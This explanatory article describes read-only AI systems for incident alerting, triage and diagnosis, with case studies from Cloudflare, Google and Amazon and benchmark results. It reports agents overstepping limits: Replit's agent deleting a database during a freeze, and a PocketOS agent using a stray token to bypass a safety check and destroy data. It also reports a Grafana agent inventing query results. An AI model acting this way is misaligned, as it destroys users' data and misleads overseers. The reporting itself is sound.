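# Read-only AI for alerting, triage, correlation and summarisation: what it can do and why it is kept from acting

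## What makes an AI deployment read-only?

A read-only AI deployment is an AI system that can query data and report to people but has no permission to change the system it monitors. Organisations usually use these deployments for alerting, triage, correlation and summarisation, with data such as server logs, security alarms, plant sensor readings and medical scans. A person decides how to respond to the findings and carries out the response.

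People also use the label loosely. Some systems called "read-only" can make extensive changes once someone approves them, and others are kept from making changes only by a written instruction.

### One alarm, from first notice to fix

On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had its worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. At 11:05 UTC its engineers changed the permissions in a database, and a query on it began to return duplicate rows. The query's output went into a configuration file for the company's bot detection. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software that routes traffic, which crashed. By 11:28 visitors to customers' sites were getting error pages.

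At 11:31 an automated test detected the failure. Such tests use telemetry, the measurements, logs and request traces that a running system produces about itself. Alerting turns telemetry into notices for people. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (SRE, the work of keeping large services running), defines an alert as a notification meant for a human to read and sent to a ticket queue, an email address or a pager. An alert sent to a pager is called a "page", and it interrupts someone.

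Triage means deciding whether an alert is real, how urgent it is and who should handle it. Cloudflare's staff started investigating at 11:32 and opened an incident call at 11:35, so they quickly decided that the problem was real and urgent. They took much longer to find its source. They first saw a poor response from Workers KV, a storage service that was affected by the fault but had not caused it.

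Correlation links alerts, changes and measurements that may belong to one event, and Cloudflare's team got this wrong for a while. The errors came and went because the database cluster was only partly updated, so every five minutes it could produce either a good file or a bad one. This pattern looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on entirely separate infrastructure, then went down by coincidence, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both. A link between two events doesn't establish a cause, and the link that mattered, to a permissions change about twenty minutes before the first errors, was much harder to notice.

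Root cause analysis is the search for the fault that started a failure, rather than its symptoms. Google defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event won't happen again in the same way, and one incident can have several. The Cloudflare incident had at least two root causes. The query did not specify a database, and the routing software crashed on an oversized file instead of rejecting it. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger.

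Remediation means changing a system to fix or contain a problem. Cloudflare's engineers began remediation long before 13:37. While they still suspected Workers KV, they manipulated traffic and limited accounts, but this did not end the outage. At 13:05 they made two services bypass the failing software, which reduced the damage although nobody yet knew the cause. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and tested an older one. At 14:30 they deployed it worldwide, and most services recovered. The rest had recovered by 17:06. Operations teams measure the time from the start of an incident until its effect on users stops, and call the average across incidents the "mean time to mitigate". The main effect of this outage lasted a little over three hours.

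Summarisation condenses many observations into an account short enough to use. Cloudflare's post ends with a timeline of about ten rows, and the first few would have helped an engineer who joined the call at one o'clock. People did almost all of this work. A read-only AI system takes over some or all of it but stops before remediation.

### Four stages, and where a recommendation belongs

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) present a human factors scheme that helps to classify these jobs. It divides work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. They also point out that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

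Alerting is mostly information acquisition, with a little analysis in the rule that compares an error rate with a limit. Correlation and summarisation are analysis. In triage, judging whether an alert is real is analysis, but calling it urgent and sending it to the database team is a decision about what people will do next.

Making a recommendation also counts as decision selection. "The bot-detection file is probably corrupt" is a finding, while "Restore the previous version of the file" picks one course of action out of several. At Cloudflare, teams were working on different repairs in parallel, and the restore turned out to be the fastest. A system that prints such a recommendation has changed nothing itself, but it has given the reader a proposal to accept or reject, rather than only evidence.

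So read-only status limits only one stage, carrying out the action, and leaves open how far the machine goes in the other three. Amazon Web Services draws the line in the same place in its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. The lowest scope, "No Agency", covers read-only systems, which may still make recommendations. For example, an assistant can search calendars and suggest a meeting time but cannot book the meeting. The next scope, "Prescribed Agency", adds the ability to make changes once an authorised person approves. Both scopes assume that a human starts the process, so a system that starts by itself whenever an alarm fires fits the lower one imperfectly, even if it never writes anything.

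### Google's autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a grade based on how the steps from monitoring to action are divided between people and the machine. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe the five levels that Google uses for its own operations.

| Level | Monitoring | Investigation | Approval of a fix | Execution | Multi-step resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | machine | people | people | people | people |
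| L1, assisted | machine | machine | people | people | people |
| L2, partial | machine | machine | people | machine | people |
| L3, high | machine | machine | machine | machine | people |
| L4, full | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine |

At L0 the machine does no more than monitor. The written definition assigns every task to people, but Google's table assigns monitoring to automation, which is closer to ordinary practice, where a simple rule or test raises the alarm. At L1 the machine also analyses the data and offers insights or suggestions, including a hypothesis about the cause. A person approves any action and carries it out by hand. At L2 the machine can make the change itself, but only after a person has explicitly approved the plan. Google uses L2 partly as a short-lived stage in which staff learn to trust the safety controls, and partly as a fallback when a safety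 check fails.

At L3, the machine detects, decides and acts without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios, often notifying someone, and leaves novel situations to people. At L4, it plans a sequence of actions, monitors their effects, tries something else or reverses a step that made matters worse, and continues until the service is stable again. The level depends more on the task than on the product. For example, AI Operator, Google's incident-response agent, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents.

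L1 is the closest of the five levels to read-only, since the machine monitors and investigates and people do the rest, but it can still include some write access. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list starting "safe, policy-compliant mitigations" among the uses of the command-line assistant at L1, provided that an automated safety service allows them. These mitigations include traffic drains, which steer users away from part of the infrastructure, and a tool needs some form of write access to start one. The levels describe how people and machines divide the work, but they don't specify what the machine's account would permit if that division broke down.

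### Three arrangements that people call read-only

In the strictest arrangement, the AI system's credentials give it no write access. A credential is the key, token or account that software uses to identify itself, and the receiving system checks what that credential allows. If it allows only queries, a command to delete something fails, whatever led the model to issue it.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on AI agents that share data, calls the point at which a model's decision turns into an event the "execution boundary" and argues that enforcement is possible only there. It cites a study of agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. When only the prompt restricted the agents, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was 48.5 to 68.5%. Adding a list of permitted tools to the prompt reduced it to between 4.0 and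 37.0%. When a filter removed the forbidden tools before the model could see them, the rate was zero. The method works because an agent can hardly call a tool it doesn't have, which also makes the zero almost true by construction.

A looser arrangement gives the system write access but adds an approval gate, where a person must accept a proposed action before the system carries it out. Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in Microsoft's cloud, has two separate controls, according to its documentation. Permissions determine what the agent can access, and run modes determine whether it needs approval before acting. In Review mode, the agent might report that an application is slow for lack of memory, propose a restart with 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and show its administrators Approve and Deny buttons. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards.

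A single setting switches the agent between Review and Autonomous modes. The default is Review for the agent as a whole but Autonomous for each incident response plan. Missing permissions don't guarantee that an agent stays read-only either, because an agent that lacks a permission asks a user for temporary access, and anyone entitled to grant it can give the agent write access during an incident. Other products also have adjustable approval settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users set how often it checks with them before acting, and some programmers prefer to let it do more on its own, as Fortune (2026) reported.

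The weakest way to make a deployment read-only is to tell a system that can write not to do so, with no gate to stop it. In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had the system under a "code and action freeze" at the time, according to Fortune (2025). He recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with changes to the platform rather than a firmer instruction: an automatic separation of development databases from live ones, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

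In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* describes how the agent, looking for a way around a problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to call an older interface of the hosting company, which lacked the safety check that newer tools have. The token permitted any action, including destroying data, although the agent's written rules forbade destructive commands that nobody had asked for. The backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so the blast radius, meaning how much one wrong action can damage, was the whole business.

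Both were coding agents set up to change things, so the two cases are weak evidence of how often a monitoring assistant would misbehave, but they do show how much protection an instruction gives. Newer models differ in how reliably they follow one. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) found that a written read-only rule stopped two models completely, while a third still broke it in 13 of 100 cases.

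An AI deployment is read-only in the strict sense only if its credentials cannot write. PocketOS shows that this must be true of every credential the system can reach, including a stray token in a file it can read.

### Borderline cases

Even a system with strictly limited credentials changes something whenever it reports. Google's AI Alert, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe as operating in a read-only mode, looks up context for a new alert before a human sees it and appends its findings to the alert in the incident management tool. This changes a record about the service but not the service itself, so posting to a ticket is compatible with read-only status. The case is less clear if other software reads the ticket. AI Alert's findings can also go to AI Operator, which acts on production systems, so a wrong note may lead to a wrong repair with no person in between.

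Paging an engineer is more disruptive than leaving a note because it interrupts work or sleep. Google warns that people who get too many pages begin to second-guess, skim or ignore them, sometimes including pages about real problems. An assistant that pages too often can therefore prolong an outage without changing anything on a server. Approval gates often don't cover paging and other messages. In Microsoft's Review mode, approval buttons appear only for operations on cloud infrastructure. Emails and posts to Teams, Microsoft's chat service, go out without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

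Reordering a queue deletes nothing, but on a busy day, when nobody reads the whole queue, the order determines which alerts people see at all. Closing an alert goes further, because it carries out a decision that nobody needs to look at it. A vendor can still call the product read-only and be literally correct, since the product hasn't changed the servers it watches. But people depend on the queue too, so a team that wants its AI only to report also has to withhold permission to close alerts.

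Reading data from a system can also slow it down. During Cloudflare's outage, the company's debugging and observability tools automatically added detail to each uncaught error, which used so much processor time that it slowed the network further. Heavy queries from an AI investigator could in principle do the same to a service that is already degraded.

### Missed problems, false alarms and base rates

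A system that sorts alerts can dismiss a real problem (a false negative) or flag a harmless event (a false positive). How much each kind of error matters depends on the base rate, which is the share of alerts that are real problems.

If 1,000 alerts arrive and 10 of them are real, the base rate is 1%. A system that recognises nine in ten real problems and wrongly flags one in ten harmless events will flag 9 real problems and 99 harmless events. Only one flag in twelve is real, and the system misses one real problem. If 500 of the 1,000 alerts were real, the same system would flag 450 real problems and 50 harmless events, so nine flags in ten would be right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when real problems are rare, because at the 1% base rate a system that dismissed every alert would be 99% accurate and miss every problem. Google recounts that its storage service Bigtable once produced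 so many alerts, so few of which reflected problems affecting users, that the team often missed the ones that did.

The harm an error does also depends on whether anything acts on it. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older routing software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers whose rules blocked bots based on that score would have shut out large numbers of real visitors, according to Cloudflare, while customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing.

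## How does a system that only reports investigate an alarm?

Investigating an alarm mostly means looking things up. A two-person SRE team at the company STCLab described its routine in an account published by CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts the container software Kubernetes. For each alert, an engineer checked the pod (the container or small group of containers that runs one part of an application), queried the metrics, searched the logs, pulled the traces and tried to work out how they fitted together. This took fifteen to twenty minutes. STCLab's software already attached error logs and links to each alert, so the team had the data and wanted a machine to do the first round of reading.

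A script could run those queries, but it would run the same ones every time. Google's podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria* contrasts scripts with agents. A script that leaves one question to a language model falls between the two. For instance, a doorbell camera could use a model to decide whether the mail carrier is in the picture and, if so, play a particular sound. In an agent, the model chooses after each result whether to request more data, run an ordinary algorithm or give its answer, without following a script.

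Birol Yildiz is chief executive of iLert, which built such an agent. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), he argues that new kinds of incident are too unpredictable for rule-based runbooks, the written procedures for handling known problems. Yet STCLab's team concluded that its runbooks mattered more than the model. The two views are compatible because an agent can read a runbook for guidance and still look elsewhere when an incident departs from it, whereas a machine that executes the runbook line by line fails.

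### From alarm to read-only session

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent of this kind at Amazon. Somarouthu's team runs the service that carries each request from users of Kiro, Amazon's coding assistant, to a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer. The agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, so the figures come from a team writing about its own product.

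At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired for one of the models because responses were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a dispatcher, a program that continuously watches the ticket queues, started an unattended agent session for it, as it does for each ticket. Thirteen minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, the ticket held a diagnosis for the on-call engineer to read. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a similar pace for the company's agent, which investigates failures in the automated testing and release of code and typically publishes a first analysis within 15 minutes. Neither is much faster than STCLab's manual routine, though the systems are too different for a fair comparison. The clearer advantage is that the agent starts immediately, even at an hour when a person might not start for some time.

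The Kiro agent reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol. It has read-only connections to AWS accounts, and it also connects to logs, tickets, release pipelines, code review and Slack. AWS describes a general way to restrict an agent's credentials for a particular task. An agent on AWS's hosting service runs under a role, whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. The agent can request temporary credentials with a "session policy", which can only take permissions away. If the role allows reading and writing but the policy allows only reading, the temporary credentials allow only reading. This restricts the agent only if it cannot go back to the broader role, so it is safer for a separate program to obtain the narrow credentials and give the agent nothing else.

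Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads and that the team can put gates on the writes. The share of writes is a poor measure of risk because one write can do more damage than thousands of reads. The agent posts findings to tickets, files tickets with the teams responsible for other systems, drafts new playbooks and corrects documentation that misled it. It is therefore read-only in the AWS accounts it investigates, but it writes to records that people and later sessions rely on.

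### 107 playbooks, loaded on demand

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. The Kiro team has written 107 "skills", each a plain-text runbook for one situation. Putting them all in the model's standing instructions would fill the context with advice about alarms that had not fired, and Somarouthu says this approach fails at about the tenth runbook. The agent instead starts with an index and opens a runbook only when a ticket matches it.

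The team handles its other knowledge similarly. Facts that every investigation needs stay loaded, while summaries of hundreds of past investigations are kept in an archive the agent can search. Somarouthu says long investigations run out of context before they reach any other limit. Google's engineers keep the text for each step to a minimum in AI Operator, their agent that can take action, for much the same reason.

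An agent also needs to know how the parts of a system depend on each other. If ten services use one slow database, all ten may look faulty, and their individual error logs may not point to the database. Malesevic and Heiser explain in *Where and how Google is deploying agentic AI to improve operations* that Google's investigation agents therefore read dependency data and a map of the system, along with its telemetry, before forming hypotheses.

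Accounts differ on how much judgement triage takes. Metaview's *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-powered observability* recounts that the company had assumed triage needed experienced engineers, then found that most of the work was mechanical and consisted of querying the right systems in the right order. Somarouthu describes triage as harder, because each answer determines the next query and the skill is knowing which five of five hundred questions to ask first. Both accounts emphasise the order of the queries, and an engineer who knows the right order can write it down in a playbook. Metaview was dealing with bug reports, though, which usually leave more time to correct a mistake than an outage does.

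The playbooks change as incidents happen. When an engineer corrects the Kiro agent, the system stores the correction and inserts it into every later session. After an unfamiliar incident, the agent drafts a new playbook, or an addition to an old one, for engineers to review. Because stored lessons carry over between sessions, one bad entry could mislead many investigations, and the software that captured these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

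### Ruling out explanations

A dip in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. Somarouthu points out that the evidence for each is in a different log and account, and has to be queried in a different language. The agent can test these hypotheses because each cause would leave different data. A bad deployment should produce errors that begin after the deployment, only on machines running the new version. If the errors began ten minutes before the deployment, the agent can drop that hypothesis. If the alarm is badly tuned, users' requests would still be succeeding.

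The team divides the Sunday investigation into five stages. Roughly, the agent establishes what the alarm covers (Orient), measures the size of the problem (Measure), decides what kind of failure it resembles (Classify), tests the competing explanations (Rule out) and posts the result (Publish). The strongest model available leads the investigation and sends smaller tasks to cheaper, faster models.

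PagerDuty, which sells software for on-call teams, has an agent that tests hypotheses in parallel. In its example, one sub-agent investigates a DNS failure (DNS translates names into network addresses), another a bad deployment, and a third a timeout in a service further down the chain. Each queries logs and metrics and returns evidence for or against its hypothesis, and the main agent presents the strongest candidate to the engineer. Engineers can watch the work and interrupt, for example to stop the agent from checking a database they have already checked. PagerDuty's developers found this harder to build than the rest, because engineers want to see each hypothesis as it arrives rather than wait five minutes for a block of text.

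Elimination can find the real fault only if it is among the explanations being tested. If it isn't, even the strongest candidate is wrong. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 began with a change to database permissions, which doesn't fit neatly into any of PagerDuty's three examples. An agent that can add hypotheses as results come in is more likely to find such a fault than one that tests a fixed set.

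The Sunday diagnosis at Kiro ruled out every explanation for the stalled responses except a production bug and capacity scaling, and it recommended a next action. The engineer still had to choose between escalating the matter and having the bug fixed. Narrowing the cause to two possibilities in thirteen minutes was useful, but it did not establish the root cause.

When a judgement call is ambiguous, the Kiro system asks models from three providers at once and gathers more evidence if they disagree. Disagreement is probably more informative than agreement, because three models given the same incomplete evidence can easily make the same mistake.

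### Tracing errors to two serving cells

Somarouthu's best example of correlation comes from an alarm on another new model, a week before the Sunday alarm. It looked like a capacity problem affecting the whole model. The team serves its models from "cells", isolated copies of the serving system that each handle part of the traffic. One log recorded failed responses, and the routing records showed which cell had handled each request. Both included a request ID, so the agent could match each error to its cell.

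Just two cells accounted for 96.5% of the errors, but Somarouthu describes the others as having none. The remaining 3.5% is unexplained, perhaps because some errors had no matching routing record. A shortage across the whole model should cause errors in every cell, roughly in proportion to its traffic. If there were ten equally busy cells, two of them would produce about 20% of the errors. The 96.5% share is therefore strong evidence against a general shortage, provided that those two cells weren't handling nearly all the traffic.

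The join showed where the errors were but not why they occurred. One remaining hypothesis was that the cells had unequal quotas (limits on how much they could use). The agent checked this with its read-only credentials and exposed a hidden bug in another system the service depends on. It needed no write access for either the correlation that narrowed the search or the check that followed. That same night, the team's playbook for rate limits gained a step for comparing cells.

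Somarouthu acknowledges that an engineer could have done the same work, but one could hardly have done it on a weekend night, during an incident, across dozens of accounts. The team that runs the agent chose this example, and it is a favourable one. It shows that the method can work, but systematic accuracy tests are needed to establish how often it does.

### Why each claim needs a link

Finally, the agent posts a brief on the ticket. In the Kiro system, each claim in the brief links to the query that produced it, and a log records every step the agent took. An engineer who doubts a claim, such as that two cells caused nearly all the errors, can open the query and check the count.

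An accident at Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, shows why readers need those links. The company's *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* describes a developer's tests of several ways to give an agent context. The developer started one run without any query tools by mistake, so the agent had no access to data. It still said it would query metrics and logs about a rise in 401 errors (responses that refuse a request because the sender has not proved who they are), and it produced a confident, well-organised root cause analysis based on queries and results it had invented.

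A reader could have caught this by looking for the queries in a log, if the surrounding software kept one, but not from the prose alone. If the model writes its own references as ordinary text, it can invent those too. Even a genuine link only shows that the data exists, and an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct query. But a reader who can open the query has a quick way to check the conclusion.

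### Google's AI Alert: two minutes before the page

The Kiro agent asks one question after another, which takes time. AI Alert, a read-only system at Google, adds context to alerts before anyone sees them. It typically has about two minutes to do this because, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain, any delay in mitigation is costly.

To meet its time budget, AI Alert runs many queries in parallel against monitoring systems, logs, records of production changes and service dependency graphs. If each query takes 20 seconds, an agent that waits for one result before sending the next query can run only six in two minutes. Running queries in parallel allows far more, but the system must choose them before it has seen most of the results. AI Alert therefore checks many things and leaves the deeper questions to the person or system that takes over the alert.

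A model then combines the results by correlating related anomalies, picking out recent software rollouts and configuration changes, and finding similar past incidents. Google wants AI Alert to supply verifiable facts rather than speculation, and every finding links to its source. An engineer might learn, for example, that a rollout began eight minutes before the alert, with a link to the rollout's record. The timing is a fact whether or not the rollout caused the alert. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues also list potential root causes among AI Alert's possible outputs, and an unconfirmed root cause is speculation even if each fact behind it has a link.

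Google has a separate tool for further investigation, called Incident Hypothesis. Once someone declares an incident, it gives the on-call engineer one credible lead on the cause and steps for verifying it. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The sources include playbooks, logs and monitoring data, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues suggest that similar past incidents may matter most. A single lead is quicker to read than a list of five, but if it is wrong, it is more likely to send everyone in the wrong direction, which is presumably why the tool includes verification steps.

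### Detectr: finding outages in complaints

All of these systems start only after an alarm, and some failures never trigger one. Engineers tend to add alert rules after a failure, so the rules mostly cover failures that have happened before. A new feature or an ordinary shift in traffic can look like a fault, so looking for unusual measurements doesn't solve the problem. Users, however, know when something they want to do has stopped working.

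Google's Detectr searches for outages in what users write on social media, in product forums and to customer support. It uses Google's Gemini models and processes the text in four passes:

1. It filters out irrelevant posts and sorts the rest into categories.
2. It clusters reports that seem to describe the same problem.
3. It removes clusters that are irrelevant or mere noise.
4. It writes a structured report on each remaining cluster for a team to triage.

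Suppose one person writes "videos just spin forever on my TV", another asks whether YouTube is down, a dozen complain about a redesigned button, and someone wants a refund for a phone. The first pass might remove the refund request. The second could group the first two posts, which a keyword search would struggle to do because they share hardly any words, and put the button complaints in a separate cluster. The third should drop the button cluster, despite its size, because nothing is broken. The fourth would report a possible failure of video playback.

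Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the number of related complaints indicates how serious a problem is, and that the effort of writing one filters out noise. This seems right for a large consumer product, but less convincing for a service with a few hundred business customers, where a total failure for one customer might produce a single support ticket. Complaints also arrive only after users have noticed the damage, whereas an automated test can fail within minutes or before anyone notices. Google therefore uses Detectr as a backstop to ordinary monitoring. Teams in Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search have adopted it, and many outages have been escalated mainly through it.

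Detectr can alert a team that many people probably have the same problem, but the complaints rarely show the cause, so someone still has to investigate, with or without an agent's help.

### Statistical grouping compared with agent investigation

Older tools for grouping alerts have the same limitation. They commonly group alerts that come from the same service within a few minutes, have similar wording, or have often fired together.

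In an example of the last of these methods, alert A fires in 2% of the five-minute windows in a 30-day month, and alert B fires in 3%. The month has 8,640 windows. If the alerts were unrelated, they would fire in the same window 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of the time, or about five times in the month. If they actually coincide 120 times, chance is a poor explanation, and the tool can present them as one group from then on.

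This count is fast, takes little compute, and gives the same answer every time, but it cannot distinguish between several explanations. A may cause B, B may cause A, a slow database may cause both, or a nightly backup may set off two otherwise unrelated alerts. Grouping by time alone is weaker still. It would have combined the failure of Cloudflare's status page with the main outage, a mistake some of Cloudflare's engineers also made.

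Google's Investigation Dashboards assemble evidence for an incident on one screen. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list four capabilities in order of difficulty: detecting anomalies, where a model flags unusual movements in a measurement; correlating changes with the alert; judging whether a finding is worth investigating; and determining whether a suspicious change, such as a recent rollout, caused the incident. Statistical tools can do the first two well, but the last two need something more. Anomaly detection by machine learning nearly tripled the number of findings (an increase of 195%), which is an improvement only if something can sort the useful findings from the rest. More than a hundred specialised "troubleshooters", built by Google's product teams, help by checking for particular symptoms in parallel.

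In the Kiro case, a grouping tool could have collected every alarm about the new model into one incident, which would have supported the mistaken idea that the whole model was short of capacity. Matching those two records and counting the results corrected that idea, and any statistical tool could have done this if someone had set it up to. The agent chose the comparison itself during the incident, then looked for a reason behind the result.

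Older methods remain useful alongside agents. Google's principles for adopting AI in operations exempt processes that conventional software already automates successfully, and an agent can run what Google's podcast calls "good old-fashioned static algorithms" as one step in an investigation. Many of Google's cloud customers have workloads too different for one fixed limit to suit them all, so a statistical model learns what is normal and raises an alert when behaviour departs from it. An alerting agent then groups these alerts and adds context.

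Grouping alerts first also prevents duplicate work. If a slow database sets off three alerts and each opens a ticket, a system that starts one session per ticket will investigate the same fault three times, and may report it as three separate problems. The Kiro team partly solves this with a shared record of escalations. An agent can add an entry only if no other agent has already added one, so ten agents looking at the same incident file one ticket with the responsible team. They still carry out ten investigations. Grouping the alerts beforehand would avoid nine of those investigations, but if the tool wrongly merged two separate faults, the second might not be investigated.

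## How often are its diagnoses and summaries right?

To measure how often an agent like Kiro's is right, researchers need many failures whose causes they already know, so they usually break a test system on purpose.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, did this 754 times, with 57 types of fault. They ran two demonstration applications on Kubernetes. OnlineBoutique is a shop made of 11 small services, and TrainTicket is a booking system with 41. The faults included wrong database passwords, full storage quotas and deliberate bugs in the code. After confirming that a fault had produced its symptoms, they recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned, an average of 599 responses per case for the shop and 1,708 for the booking system.

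An agent receives a description of the symptom and queries these recordings as if the system were live. It chooses its own queries but cannot change anything, so the test is close to a read-only deployment. Every model also investigates exactly the same incident, which live tests can't guarantee because the same fault may be severe in one run and mild in the next. At the end, the agent names the faulty component and the type of fault, and its answer counts as right only if both match.

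### Results for eleven models

Each model worked in the same simple loop, with at most 20 steps per case. The table's last column gives the share of cases in which the model collected all the evidence needed to confirm the cause.

| Model | Right cause, OnlineBoutique | Right cause, TrainTicket | Full evidence, OnlineBoutique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 53% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 63% | 57% |
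| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 68% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 59% | 64% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 25% | 55% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 26% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 26% | 19% |

The best joint accuracy was 0.78 on the shop and 0.68 on the booking system, and the averages were 0.59 and 0.49. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since Wang and colleagues ran their tests, so these figures probably understate what the best current models can do.

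Many wrong answers were partly right. On OnlineBoutique, GPT-5 found the faulty component in 86% of cases but often misjudged what was wrong with it. On TrainTicket, where services share a database, agents also made the opposite error, recognising a database fault but blaming one of the services that logged it.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the kind of fault. Just over half of the 754 cases are in categories the benchmark rates as easy, such as a container that won't start and leaves an error message explaining why. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones. The best model on the hard cases, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29%. The hard cases involved overloaded processors and slow or unreliable networks, where every component may look healthy while the slowness spreads from service to service. The agents could read alerts based on fixed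 thresholds but could not query the underlying measurements, so an agent with full access to them might do better.

A company can't use the table to estimate how accurate the AI will be on its own incidents, because those will have a different mix of easy and hard faults. An incident may also involve several faults at once, whereas each test case has one.

### Correct diagnoses without proof

For each case, Wang and colleagues listed the facts needed to confirm the cause, about three on average, and every query that would reveal them. Agents could collect the facts in different ways and still get full credit.

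GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on OnlineBoutique and 29.4% on TrainTicket. Its diagnosis was correct in 68% of cases on each, so the evidence was incomplete for nearly half of its correct diagnoses on OnlineBoutique and more than two-fifths on TrainTicket.

One agent investigated a shipping service that had no working connection to its pods. A Kubernetes service finds its pods by their labels, and this one was looking for "shipping_service", while the pod's label was "shippingservice", without the underscore. The agent correctly reported a mismatch, but this was a good guess, because it never looked up the pod's label. A service can also lose its connections because its pods have crashed or aren't ready.

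Another agent blamed a slowdown on a deliberate delay in a product catalogue's code. The alerts showed that the 90th-percentile response time (the time within which nine requests in ten finish) had risen from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000. The agent never opened the code, which did contain a three-second pause. A slow network can produce a similar alert but needs a very different fix.

To check whether the evidence lists left out other valid ways to prove a cause, the researchers read 100 investigations by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B that had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults. Only five had proved the cause in a way the lists didn't include.

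Guessing probably works better in this test than it would in production. The agents received a list of the permitted components and fault types, so a familiar error message could be enough to pick the right label. An on-call engineer has no such list and usually needs to know exactly which setting is wrong to fix it. Links like those in Kiro's briefs don't help if the agent never ran the query that would settle the diagnosis, because there is no result to link to and the engineer has to run the query.

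Some models had the opposite problem. In 21.7% of the OnlineBoutique cases, Qwen3-14B collected all the evidence but still gave the wrong answer. Links to the queries would help in those cases, because a reader could find the right cause in the evidence the model misread.

### More thorough agents, and mixed results from runbooks

The software that runs an agent affects how fully it supports its diagnoses with evidence. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in several kinds of agent software, each with a limit of 50 diagnostic queries. On OnlineBoutique, the model made only about seven queries in a simple loop, got 81% of the causes right and gave full evidence in 68% of cases. In Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, it made about twelve queries, got 86% of the causes right and gave full evidence in 83% of cases, but processed more than twice as much text per case. On TrainTicket, switching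 from the simple loop to Codex raised correct causes from 55% to 67% and full evidence from 38% to 81%. Stopping too early therefore seems to be partly a fault of the surrounding software, which a team can change without waiting for a better model.

Runbooks helped less than STCLab's experience would suggest. The researchers gave three models general runbooks distilled from GPT-5's successful investigations, and average accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on OnlineBoutique fell from 70% to 63%. Showing the models three complete past investigations with similar symptoms raised average accuracy on OnlineBoutique from 70% to 79%, but slightly reduced it on TrainTicket. Similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past investigation can also mislead an agent. STCLab's runbooks may have been more useful because its engineers wrote them for their own system.

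### Guessing causes from real incident reports

Real outages are often stranger than artificial faults. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed the sentences that revealed the cause or the repair, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models to supply what was missing.

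The models had no logs or other data to query, so the test measures how well a model can guess the cause of an outage from its description. It is weak evidence of how well an agent that can investigate would do. The test is closer to pasting a new ticket into a chatbot and asking for the likely cause.

The researchers graded by hand the causes that three of the models, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, proposed for 125 incidents each. Only 99 of the 375 proposed causes (26.4%) were right. Seven of those matched the published cause precisely, and the other 92 were correct in substance but left out details. The three models scored almost identically, with 34, 32 and 33 correct answers.

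Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 had errors of reasoning. The largest group, 103, was classed only as other errors, so it is unclear why many of these answers were wrong. The models declined to name a cause only 16 times. Symptoms often fit several causes, so a careful engineer would presumably have said "I can't tell from this" much more often.

The proposed repairs were right about as often, in 25.9% of cases, but invention was far more common, accounting for 177 of the 278 wrong repairs.

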